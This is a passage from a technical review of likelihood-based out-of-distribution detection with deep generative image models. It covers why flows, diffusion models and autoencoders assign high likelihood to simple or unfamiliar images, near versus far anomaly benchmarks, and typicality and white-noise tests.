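Image models have improved greatly since Glow. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) lists 3.81 bits per dimension for Glow and 2.99 for TarFlow, a later flow, on 64×64 ImageNet photographs. If a poor fit caused the inversion, better models might have removed it.

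Diffusion models can also assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to their training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) trained one on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood to separate the training images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.091, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the model usually assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. Flows do about as badly on this pair, with an AUROC below 0.1 according to *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

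Their score was a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so a more exact calculation might have corrected the order. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) estimated the likelihood itself from the model's differential equation, and house numbers still scored higher. They no longer did when the diffusion model was trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier instead of on pixels, so the failure depends on how the input is represented as well as on the type of model.

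Diffusion likelihoods can detect some unfamiliar image sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet missed images of textures but detected photographs of plants and animals fairly well.

Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that carries noise to data. There is less published evidence for this method, and it concerns altered images more than images from other datasets. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) cites a finding by Ben-Hamu and colleagues that pasting a grey patch into an image raised its likelihood under a flow-based model.

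### The densest images in a diffusion model

Testing a model on one unfamiliar dataset after another reveals only some of the regions where its density is high. Karczewski and colleagues searched directly for the images with the highest density. An ordinary stochastic sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step as it turns noise into an image. Their sampler runs this process part of the way, then continues with only the deterministic part of each step. If the data were Gaussian, these deterministic steps would lead, up to a small error, to the most probable clean image given the noisy image where they began.

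Photographs are not Gaussian, so the method carries no such guarantee for them, and Karczewski and colleagues checked the results. With a model of CIFAR-10, they compared the output with 512 ordinary samples that continued from the same noisy image. None of the ordinary samples was more probable, at any of the noise levels they tried. The average scores of complete samples, in bits per dimension, also differed widely:

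| Training data | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.17 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

Negative scores correspond to densities above one. For the faces, the gap comes to almost a million bits per image.

The high-density images did not look like photographs. Switching off the fresh noise early, while the image was still very noisy, produced blank pictures. Switching it off later produced cartoon-like drawings, and switching it off later still produced blurred images. The training sets for these models contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates a compressed code and then decodes it into an image, showed similar effects even when each prompt began with "A photo of".

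These images came from a special sampler, so Karczewski and colleagues also altered real ones. They blurred 192 test photographs of faces at six strengths, giving 1,344 images including the originals. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. The comparison is clean because blurring removes detail but keeps the person, pose and background the same. A density threshold meant to catch faulty pictures could therefore miss those from a camera drifting out of focus, because their scores would rise.

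They then compared each image's likelihood with its size as a PNG, a lossless format that compresses simple images into smaller files. Smaller files had higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%. However, the calculation included the blurred copies. Heavy blur shrinks the file and raises the likelihood, so part of the correlation reflects the effect already shown in the blur experiment, and the correlation among ordinary photographs could be lower.

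### Density and detail in ordinary images

*Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025) repeated the file-size comparison with EDM2, a diffusion model of ImageNet photographs that works on compressed codes. The correlation was still strong but lower than in the earlier study, reaching 84% at most. It was highest for the density at an intermediate noise level, not for the density of the finished code.

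The study also reversed the direction of the blur experiment by changing the density and watching the image. In each sampling step, their method multiplies the gradient of the log-density by

$$\eta_t(x) = 1 + \frac{\sqrt{2D}\;\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\|\sigma_t\nabla\log p_t(x)\|^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level, and $q$ is the desired position in the range of typical log-densities, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability $q$. At $q = 0.5$ the factor is 1 and the sampler works as usual. For pure noise with 3,072 dimensions, the denominator is about 3,072, so asking for the 99th percentile changes the factor only to about 1.06.

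A high $q$ gave smooth images and a low $q$ gave richly textured ones, with the subject largely unchanged. Karczewski and colleagues also explain an older trick for removing detail, shrinking the starting noise towards zero. This raises the density of the finished image only if a small move of the noise towards zero pushes the image in a direction of rising density. They found that this condition held for 97% of the starting points in a CIFAR-10 model and for all those they tested in EDM2.

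Density therefore varies with detail among images that are normal under the model. It also varies by subject. The log-likelihoods of "fox" and "whistle" images differed significantly under the ImageNet model. A single threshold would reject ordinary images from one class more often than those from the other.

*Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, a recent paper, reports the opposite pattern, with higher probabilities for sharper ImageNet photographs than for blurrier ones. Its model is a network that outputs a log-density directly and is trained with a flow-matching loss as part of the objective. The evidence is a display of the test images with the highest and lowest densities. Those images also differ in subject and background, so the comparison is less controlled than blurring the same photograph. The result may still mean that some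 current models do not assign higher likelihood to blurrier images, and running the blur experiment on this model would settle the question.

Models of this kind appear to give reproducible densities. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, by Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), finds that the estimated log-probabilities do not depend on which images the model was trained on, and that they vary strongly with image content.

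Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under four very different models and found much the same order in each: Glow, PixelCNN++, the diffusion model from Guth and colleagues, and iGPT, a transformer that predicts images pixel by pixel. Smooth images with plain backgrounds ranked highest and busy, textured ones lowest. The diffusion model's ranking correlated at 0.89 with PixelCNN++'s and 0.75 with iGPT's, even though it was trained on ImageNet. The higher density of the house numbers would then be one case of a bias towards smooth images that is already present within the training distribution.

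Perhaps the models rank simple images highly because the training set contains many of them. To test this, Lu and colleagues retrained three models on only the tenth of CIFAR-10 with the lowest density, and then on the single lowest-density image, which was the same image for all three. They measured how closely each new ranking of the test images matched the ranking from full training, using two stages of each retraining run:

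| Training data | iGPT | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Lowest-density tenth | 0.80 and 0.94 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.91 and 0.98 |
| One image | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.89 and 0.84 | 0.13 and 0.13 |

The models still assigned higher likelihood to simple images than to complex ones after training only on complex images, so the frequency of simple images in CIFAR-10 cannot be the main cause. But even complex photographs contain smooth patches, from which a model could learn that neighbouring pixels tend to match. After training on a single image, PixelCNN++ no longer produced this ranking and instead assigned higher likelihood to images that resembled the training image in colour and texture. Glow produced part of the ranking before any training, which suggests that its architecture contributes.

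Lu and colleagues also tested how robust the original inversion is by adding faint Gaussian noise to the SVHN house numbers. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 then scored them below the CIFAR-10 images. They give the noise variance as 0.0064, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. But the pixel variance of SVHN rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 of the 256 brightness steps. Noise that faint is barely visible and leaves every digit readable. The variance of SVHN also stayed well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, which counts against the variance explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed.

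## Anomalies close to the training data

The house numbers in SVHN have no subject in common with CIFAR-10, but their pixels have roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. For this reason, Nalisnick and colleagues describe SVHN as sitting inside CIFAR-10. A photograph of a bus belongs to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes but is close to the training data in another way, because it looks much like the cars and trucks there. A density model can fail on both kinds of image, but for different reasons.

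### Three senses of closeness

Closeness in pixel values can be measured between two images or between two sets of images. For two images, it is the distance between their lists of pixel values. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues used this distance in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) to find the real photographs nearest to a set of generated images, and the matches often had the same background as the generated image but a different subject. For two sets, one compares statistics such as the mean and variance of the pixel values, and by this measure images of house numbers fall within CIFAR-10's range.

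Closeness in learned features is measured by the distance between the activations two images produce in a trained network, usually in the last layer before the class scores. Valdenegro-Toro defines near and far OOD by this distance. The distance depends on the network and is less reliable for unusual images. Sehwag and colleagues found several generated images whose nearest real neighbours in feature space belonged to a different class, which they attribute to the network having few unusual images to learn from.

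Images are close in meaning when they depict similar things. Benchmarks usually reduce what an image depicts to its class label, but people still disagree about where the distribution ends. Valdenegro-Toro counts a dog as OOD if its breed is missing from the training set. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count a blurry dog as in-distribution because a classifier should still recognise it as a dog.

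An anomaly just outside the edge of the data usually passes a density threshold because the threshold must be low enough to keep rare inliers, as in the earlier kernel example. Images of house numbers pass because they score higher than typical inliers. An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests this second kind of failure, since overlap between the scores would not by itself push it that low.

### The near and far groups in OpenOOD

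OpenOOD is a collection of shared test sets and code for comparing detectors. In its first version, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, near OOD sets differ from the training data only in meaning, while far OOD sets also differ obviously in visual style. Version 1.5 uses these groups:

| Training data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
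| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories that are in a larger version of ImageNet but not among the 1,000 training classes. NINCO has 5,879 images that people checked by hand to make sure they contain none of the training classes. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still uses both. Overlap with the training data is a practical problem for near sets. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images because they overlapped with CIFAR.

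Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD sets for CIFAR-10 by content and meaning. ImageNet's classes were too varied for that, so they grouped its OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near OOD sets for ImageNet are therefore harder by definition, and a detector's lower score on them is not independent evidence that closeness causes the difficulty. The change of criterion also moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O into ImageNet's far group between the first version and version 1.5.

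Zhang and colleagues expect the far sets for CIFAR-10 to be easier to detect because they differ from it in both meaning and low-level statistics. The inversion on SVHN contradicts this for density models of pixels, and it does not always hold for classifier-based detectors either. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) lists results for six leading detectors, two of which did slightly better on the near group when CIFAR-100 was the training data.

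Version 1.5 formally defines OOD data as data from a distribution that has nearly all of its mass where the training distribution has practically none. The definition does not involve distance. Random static meets it, and so do bus photographs if the training distribution contains no buses.

Other researchers have criticised the division or proposed alternatives. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) objects that benchmarks sort OOD data by inconsistent and subjective standards, so some are trivial and others include images that are practically undetectable. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) ranks unfamiliar classes by how hard they are for a particular model to detect, so which classes count as near or far depends on the model. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?*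 (2025) argues that the usual near sets are not near enough and adds an "adjacent" category. For example, a detector trained on some facial expressions might encounter the same face with a different expression.

### Leaving out one digit

Withholding one class from training is a simple way to obtain anomalies that share the style of the training data. Tonnaer (2023), in *Linearly Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representations and their Out-of-Distribution Behaviour*, a doctoral thesis, did this with the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each digit, Tonnaer trained VAEs on about 54,000 images of the other nine. The test compared about 9,000 new images of those nine digits with about 6,000 images of the missing one, using the VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood as the score. One VAE had 2 hidden variables and the other had 32. Their AUROCs, ordered from the largest fall to the only rise, were:

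| Missing digit | 2 hidden variables | 32 hidden variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The larger model did worse on every digit except 4, and the reconstructions suggest why. The small model turned digits left out of training into familiar ones, which left a large error, while the large model reproduced them quite well. Tonnaer conjectures that the larger model has enough capacity to represent these new digits and therefore gives them too high a density. This would be over-generalisation close to the data, since the new digits consist of the same kinds of strokes as the familiar ones.

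The result for the digit 7 fits this explanation well. Its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.51, and the scores of the 7s overlapped almost completely with those of the familiar digits. The AUROC for the digit 1 fell further, from 0.73 to 0.09, which means that most 1s scored higher than most images of familiar digits. Overlap alone cannot explain this. A 1 is a single stroke, and *Clustering and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with L2 Normalized Deep Auto-Encoder Representations* (2018) found that an autoencoder reconstructed 1s quite well even when its training set included only a tenth of them. The fall for the digit 1 is therefore probably due to both over-generalisation near the data and the tendency of simple images to score high.

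A larger model worked better in Tonnaer's main application, finding surface defects on 3D-printed products. Increasing the number of hidden variables from 2 to 32 raised the AUROC for all five types of defect, for example from 0.70 to 0.80 for shrink holes and from 0.75 to 0.86 for eroded edges. A further increase to 64 made little difference. Two variables were apparently too few to represent even the normal products. Defects that affected more pixels tended to be easier to detect.

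Tonnaer concludes that a model should represent the normal data well without becoming so general that it includes anomalies. The two experiments favour different sizes, and normal data alone would not have shown which was right. Šmídl, Bím and Pevný (2019), in *Anomaly scores for generative models*, name two main obstacles to detecting anomalies with neural networks: the difficulty of choosing a network's settings without known anomalies, and the lack of a well-founded score.

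### Photographs and drawings near ImageNet

Sehwag and colleagues looked at images near ImageNet using DenseFlow, a normalizing flow with state-of-the-art likelihoods on that dataset. They report the average negative log-likelihood of each set, apparently in bits per dimension, so lower values mean higher likelihood:

| Images scored | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 3.4 |
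| Ordinary samples from a diffusion model | 3.3 |
| ImageNet-O, images close to the ImageNet distribution | 2.9 |
| Diffusion samples steered towards unusual images | 2.8 |
| Artistic renditions | 2.5 |
| Sketches | 1.2 |

All the other sets had a higher likelihood than the real photographs. Sketches had by far the highest, although they are rare in the training data. They also tend to have large blank areas, so their score probably reflects their simplicity more than their closeness to ImageNet. ImageNet-O is a better test of near anomalies, and its likelihood was also higher, by 0.5. But its images may be smoother on average than ImageNet's, and Sehwag and colleagues did not measure this. They also report only averages, which are not enough to calculate an AUROC.

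Whether these scores are errors depends on the task. If a blurry image of a dog counts as in-distribution because its class is familiar, so does a drawing of a dog. A classifier's filter should then accept the drawing, but a filter meant to admit only photographs should reject it.

Sehwag and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and steered a diffusion model towards images with low density under it. A second guiding term kept the images realistic. These images were unusual in feature space, but DenseFlow gave them a higher likelihood in pixel space than real photographs. Across 2,000 real ImageNet photographs, a diffusion model's likelihood also correlated poorly with how isolated each image was among its neighbours in feature space.

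### Reconstruction error away from the data

An ordinary autoencoder compresses an input $x$ to a short code $g(x)$ and decodes it as $f(g(x))$. Anomaly detectors built on it score an input by its reconstruction error $\|x - f(g(x))\|^2$. When a VAE's decoder has Gaussian noise, the same error largely determines the first term of its likelihood bound. The good reconstructions of missing digits therefore help explain their high likelihood scores in Tonnaer's experiment.

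Using reconstruction error as an anomaly score assumes that normal inputs lie on the data manifold and anomalies lie off it. Šmídl and colleagues object that a network can learn the manifold only where it has training data, so the error is not guaranteed to be large elsewhere. They trained an autoencoder on points scattered around a short stretch of a parabola. The error matched the shape of the curve well, but it was also low in areas with no data. They believe that earlier successes with this score were due to luck, because the anomalies happened to lie outside such areas.

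A simpler example uses data on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), with an autoencoder that replaces each point with the nearest point on the line through the data. The point (0.5, 0.6), right next to the data, has a mean squared error of 0.0025, while the distant point (100, 100) has an error of zero. Detection therefore depends on an anomaly's direction from the data, and distance along the line has no effect.

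Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that an optimal linear autoencoder reconstructs every point on a flat surface through the data without error, including points arbitrarily far from the data. Many nonlinear networks use ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. Bouman and Heskes argue that beyond the edge of the data no more units switch on or off, so the network becomes linear there and can fail in the same way.

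Bouman and Heskes also found failures on images. A convolutional autoencoder with a two-dimensional code, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, reconstructed one artificial image with an error of 0.014, although the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The image shared some features with the digits but resembled none of them. Another network, trained on 0s and 1s, failed similarly in a region between the two classes, on an image that mixed features of both. Bouman and Heskes found these images by searching for them, and whether such failures appeared depended on the chosen digits and the network's random starting point. The experiments show that severe failures exist, but not how often a natural anomaly would cause one.

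Maximum likelihood penalises a density model, if only slightly, for placing mass away from the data. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) point out that autoencoder training has no similar penalty for reconstructing inputs from outside the training distribution. Their autoencoder, trained on MNIST, reproduced plain black images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits. It failed to reproduce a shirt, so it was not copying every input.

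Scoring an input by the density of its code does not solve the problem either, because the encoder gives many inputs the same code. When the data lie along the diagonal, (0, 1) has the same code as (0.5, 0.5), although it is well off the line. Šmídl and colleagues therefore multiply two densities, one for the position along the manifold and one for the distance from it. The first density would be low at (100, 100), and the second would be low at (0, 1).

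### Densities of classifier features

If pixel densities mostly measure smoothness, a density over features that reflect the subject of an image should do better. Ding and colleagues found that it no longer favoured house numbers. Two other studies tested both near and far anomalies with CIFAR-10 as the training data. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, trained a Glow flow on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier, after scaling each feature vector to length one. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of a similar classifier and calculated its likelihood from the model's differential equation. The AUROCs, beside those of two simpler scores from the same classifiers and the pixel result from Heng and colleagues, were:

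| Score | SVHN (far) | CIFAR-100 (near) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood on pixels (Heng and colleagues) | 0.091 | not listed |
| Flow density on features (Cook and colleagues) | 0.961 | 0.859 |
| Classifier's highest class probability (Cook and colleagues) | 0.886 | 0.859 |
| Diffusion likelihood on features (Järve and colleagues) | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in features (Järve and colleagues) | 0.927 | 0.897 |

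Switching to features reversed the ranking of the SVHN house numbers. For CIFAR-100, however, the flow did no better than the classifier's confidence, and the diffusion likelihood did worse than a simple nearest-neighbour distance. An AUROC of 0.865 also leaves many errors. When the threshold was set so that the diffusion likelihood classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 63% of the other, compared with 26% for SVHN.

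A likely reason is that a classifier keeps the information needed to separate its ten classes and can discard the rest. A house number has few of the features of an animal or vehicle, so its activations are unusual. A bus shares wheels, windows and a boxy outline with a truck, and training did not require the classifier to tell them apart. If the two produce nearly the same features, no density over those features can separate them.

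Features do not solve the problem for every far set either. With ImageNet as the training data and ResNet-50 as the classifier, Cook and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.982 on Textures, ahead of 0.904 for the best of four rival detectors. On iNaturalist, which version 1.5 of OpenOOD counts as far, they reached only 0.818, against 0.964 for the best rival. The result depends heavily on the classifier. With features from a transformer instead, their AUROC on iNaturalist rose to 0.922, higher than all four rivals achieved with the transformer.

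The two studies also found different effects of longer training. Cook and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data. When they continued to about 1,000 passes, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.961 to 0.844, because the likelihood of the house numbers rose as well. The best stopping point came long before the likelihood of held-out normal data began to fall, so it could not be found by monitoring that likelihood. Järve and colleagues found the opposite with their diffusion model, whose likelihoods separated anomalies from inliers after 2,000 passes but not after about 60.

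Järve and colleagues, who also prove that density gives an optimal ranking if anomalies are uniformly distributed, tested their method on all of OpenOOD's near and far groups for three training sets. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. Each cell gives the near AUROC first and the far AUROC second:

| Score on classifier features | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
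| Diffusion likelihood | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.76, 0.79 | 0.52, 0.64 |
| Density of a simple Gaussian | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.67 | 0.71, 0.77 |
| Best of six established detectors | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.81, 0.83 | 0.84, 0.94 |

The diffusion likelihood came fairly close to the best detectors on the two CIFAR sets, but on ImageNet-200 it was barely better than guessing for near anomalies and poor for far ones. Information lost in the features cannot be the main cause, because the nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.82 and 0.93 with the same features. Even the Gaussian, a much cruder density model, did better than the diffusion likelihood. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or needed longer training for 200 classes.

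## High density without probability mass

A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher densities to images of house numbers than to its training photographs, yet its samples never look like house numbers. This is possible because a region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density, and in thousands of dimensions volumes can differ even more than densities do. Karczewski and colleagues found the same pattern in diffusion models: in practice, ordinary samplers never returned the blank and cartoon-like images with the highest densities. Researchers dispute whether the true distribution of photographs is also dense where the house numbers lie, or whether only the model's distribution is.

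### A Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions

Take a standard Gaussian with as many dimensions $d$ as a CIFAR-10 image has, so that each of the 3,072 coordinates is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2,$$

which is highest at the centre. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squared draws that average 1 each, so it comes to about 3,072, and the distance itself is about 55.4. This sum varies little, and 95% of samples lie between 54.0 and 56.8 from the centre. The log-density there is about 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats lower than at the centre, or 0.72 bits per dimension. For comparison, Glow's gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs was 1.075 bits per dimension.

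A sample would land near the centre only if all 3,072 coordinates were close to zero. The density is about $10^{500}$ times higher in a thin shell at distance 27.7 from the centre than in one of equal thickness at 55.4, but the outer shell has about $10^{924}$ times the volume, so a sample is about $10^{424}$ times as likely to land there.

### The typical set

Information theorists call the region where samples land the typical set. The entropy $H$ of a distribution is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over its samples. A sequence of $N$ independent draws belongs to the typical set if its own average is within a small number $\epsilon$ of the entropy:

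$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(x_n) - H\right| \le \epsilon.$$

As $N$ grows, the probability that a sequence falls in this set approaches one. For a single draw from the Gaussian above, the condition becomes $\tfrac12\,|d - \|x\|^2| \le \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 100$ nats, it holds at distances between 53.6 and 57.2 from the centre. This shell contains about 99% of samples and excludes the centre itself.

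*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed that deep models behave like this Gaussian. The all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on the paper's FashionMNIST model, but the model never generated one. An anomaly detector should therefore check whether an input lies in the typical set, and reject inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

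The theorem about typical sets applies to long sequences of independent draws, not to a single image. *SCOPED* (2025), which applies typicality to diffusion models, defends its use on single inputs by citing the Gaussian shell. But in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) note that they know of such concentration results only for densities whose logarithm is concave and for random processes whose statistics stay the same along the sequence. Photographs need not fit either description.

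A typicality test can fail when the normal inputs come from a mixture. Suppose half come from the standard Gaussian and half from one with twice the standard deviation, as a crude stand-in for smooth and textured photographs. Their values of $-\log p$ then form two narrow clusters 2,129 nats apart, with the entropy midway between them and hardly any inliers near it. Anomalies drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.3 would have values almost exactly equal to the entropy, so the test would rank practically all of them as more normal than any inlier.

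### Testing for typicality

Nobody can write down the typical set of a deep network, so Nalisnick and colleagues test for it using likelihoods alone. For a batch of $M$ inputs the procedure is:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training set and use the result as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of size $M$, with replacement, from normal data held out of training. The experiments used 50 batches from 5,000 images.
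3. For each batch, compute the distance between its average negative log-likelihood and the estimated entropy.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
5. Compute the same distance for a new batch, and reject the batch if the distance exceeds the threshold.

Almost all the work happens before deployment. The table lists the share of anomalous batches that the test rejected. NotMNIST contains images of letters in many typefaces.

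| Model and training data | Anomalies | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test rejected at most 5% of normal batches in these settings. Averaging 25 scores reduces their random spread to a fifth, which makes a modest shift in the mean visible, but a larger batch does not help if the mean does not shift. The PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost the same likelihoods. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each held 150 images. With a Glow trained on CelebA faces, the average likelihood of the CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average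 likelihood of new faces was, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and keep the faces.

With a flow, one can also run a more literal test by mapping the input to noise and checking whether it lies about $\sqrt d$ from the centre. This test did much worse on the best-known cases. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected only 35% of batches of 25 house-number images, and with one trained on FashionMNIST, it rejected no MNIST batches. The results fit the earlier finding that a flow's volume term accounts for most of the inversion, because distance in noise space doesn't include that term.

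### Results for single inputs

A filter in front of a classifier usually has to judge one input at a time. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) describes this as the hardest setting for the typicality test, but reports clear gains in it with its own diffusion model. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) measured how much the test helps with models trained by flow matching. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, scoring images by their distance from the average log-likelihood raised the AUROC for images of house numbers from 0.105 to 0.790. It also raised the AUROC for blurred CIFAR-10 images, which score too high under plain likelihood, from 0.20 to 0.68.

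For CelebA faces, however, the AUROC fell from 0.496 to 0.421, which is worse than guessing. The faces' likelihoods overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 but were more concentrated, so many were closer to the average than those of the normal images. This is a milder form of the failure in the mixture example. When Bomatter and colleagues mixed house numbers with normal CIFAR-10 photographs, the images that the test ranked as most anomalous were all CIFAR-10 photographs, including simple ones with plain backgrounds. CIFAR-10 images had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods in that comparison, so they do not occupy a thin shell as samples from a Gaussian do.

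### Wang and colleagues' white-noise test

A typicality test reduces an image to one number and can miss patterns that don't change that number. Suppose a model maps each image to 3,072 values that should be independent standard Gaussian noise, but an anomaly makes every value 1. Its squared distance from the centre is exactly 3,072, so it lies in the middle of the typical shell, even though the pattern is obvious from the values themselves.

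Wang and colleagues therefore look for patterns across the values. The test subtracts an autoregressive model's prediction of each pixel value from the actual value and rescales the remainder. For normal images, an accurate model leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with one another, which statisticians call white noise. An anomaly contains structure the model did not learn to predict, so some correlation should remain. The test measures it with the Box–Pierce statistic,

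$$Q = d\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^{\,2},$$

where $\hat\rho_l$ is the estimated correlation between residuals $l$ places apart. With 10 such distances, independent residuals give a $Q$ of about 10. A single correlation of 0.1 in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels adds about 3,072 × 0.01 = 31. For images, Wang and colleagues use only distances that compare a pixel with those directly above or below it, because other distances mostly add noise.

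The predictions require only the mean of each pixel value given the earlier ones, which is easier to learn than a full density. A single Gaussian fitted to the pixels can provide these means, and each prediction is then a linear function of the earlier values. The table compares the AUROCs for single images. The likelihood and typicality columns use a deep autoregressive model. Typicality is measured as the distance from the median log-likelihood of the inliers.

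| Training data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Typicality | White noise, deep model | White noise, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

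The Gaussian produced the best score in five of the six rows, although it does not model objects such as faces or digits. Many of these pairs of datasets must therefore differ in simple correlations between neighbouring pixels, and success on them is weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar content. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing vehicles and all animals except insects from CIFAR-100, so that the remaining classes had little in common with CIFAR-10. The AUROC of the white-noise test dropped to 0.58 with the deep model and 0.60 with the Gaussian. It reached 0.84 when they applied the test to the part of each image that a VAE failed to reconstruct, instead of to the pixels.

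The plain Gaussian trained on CIFAR-10 also usually gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.02, so this inversion does not require a deep network. Wang and colleagues conclude that the inversion does not show that a deep model is badly calibrated, since the same models contain enough information to detect many of these anomalies.

Bomatter and colleagues apply a related idea to the noise that a flow-matching model assigns to an image. Their test checks whether the individual values follow a standard Gaussian and whether they are free of repeating patterns, then uses whichever result is stronger evidence of an anomaly. The AUROC was 0.946 for house numbers and 0.671 for faces, both well above the typicality test's scores. But the model mapped large patches of constant background in ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs to visibly non-Gaussian noise, so the test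 can reject normal images of simple scenes.

### Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's objection

These tests often work, but their success does not establish why the likelihoods failed. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the typical-set explanation. They dispute the claim that images of house numbers have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the typical set of the model, but later researchers took them to mean the typical set of the data.

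The claim about the data requires house numbers to lie in the support of the photograph distribution, the region where its density is above zero. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible because they would not expect to draw a house number from that distribution, however many samples they took. They concede that nobody can test this, but they derive two consequences of overlapping supports that they regard as further evidence against the overlap.

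No detector can perfectly separate two datasets whose distributions have overlapping support, since some inputs could have come from either, but the errors may be too rare to matter. For example, normal inputs might come from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and anomalies from one with the same centre and half the standard deviation. The two have the same support, but the anomalies lie about 27.7 from the centre and the normal inputs about 55.4, so a boundary at distance 40 would almost never misclassify an input.

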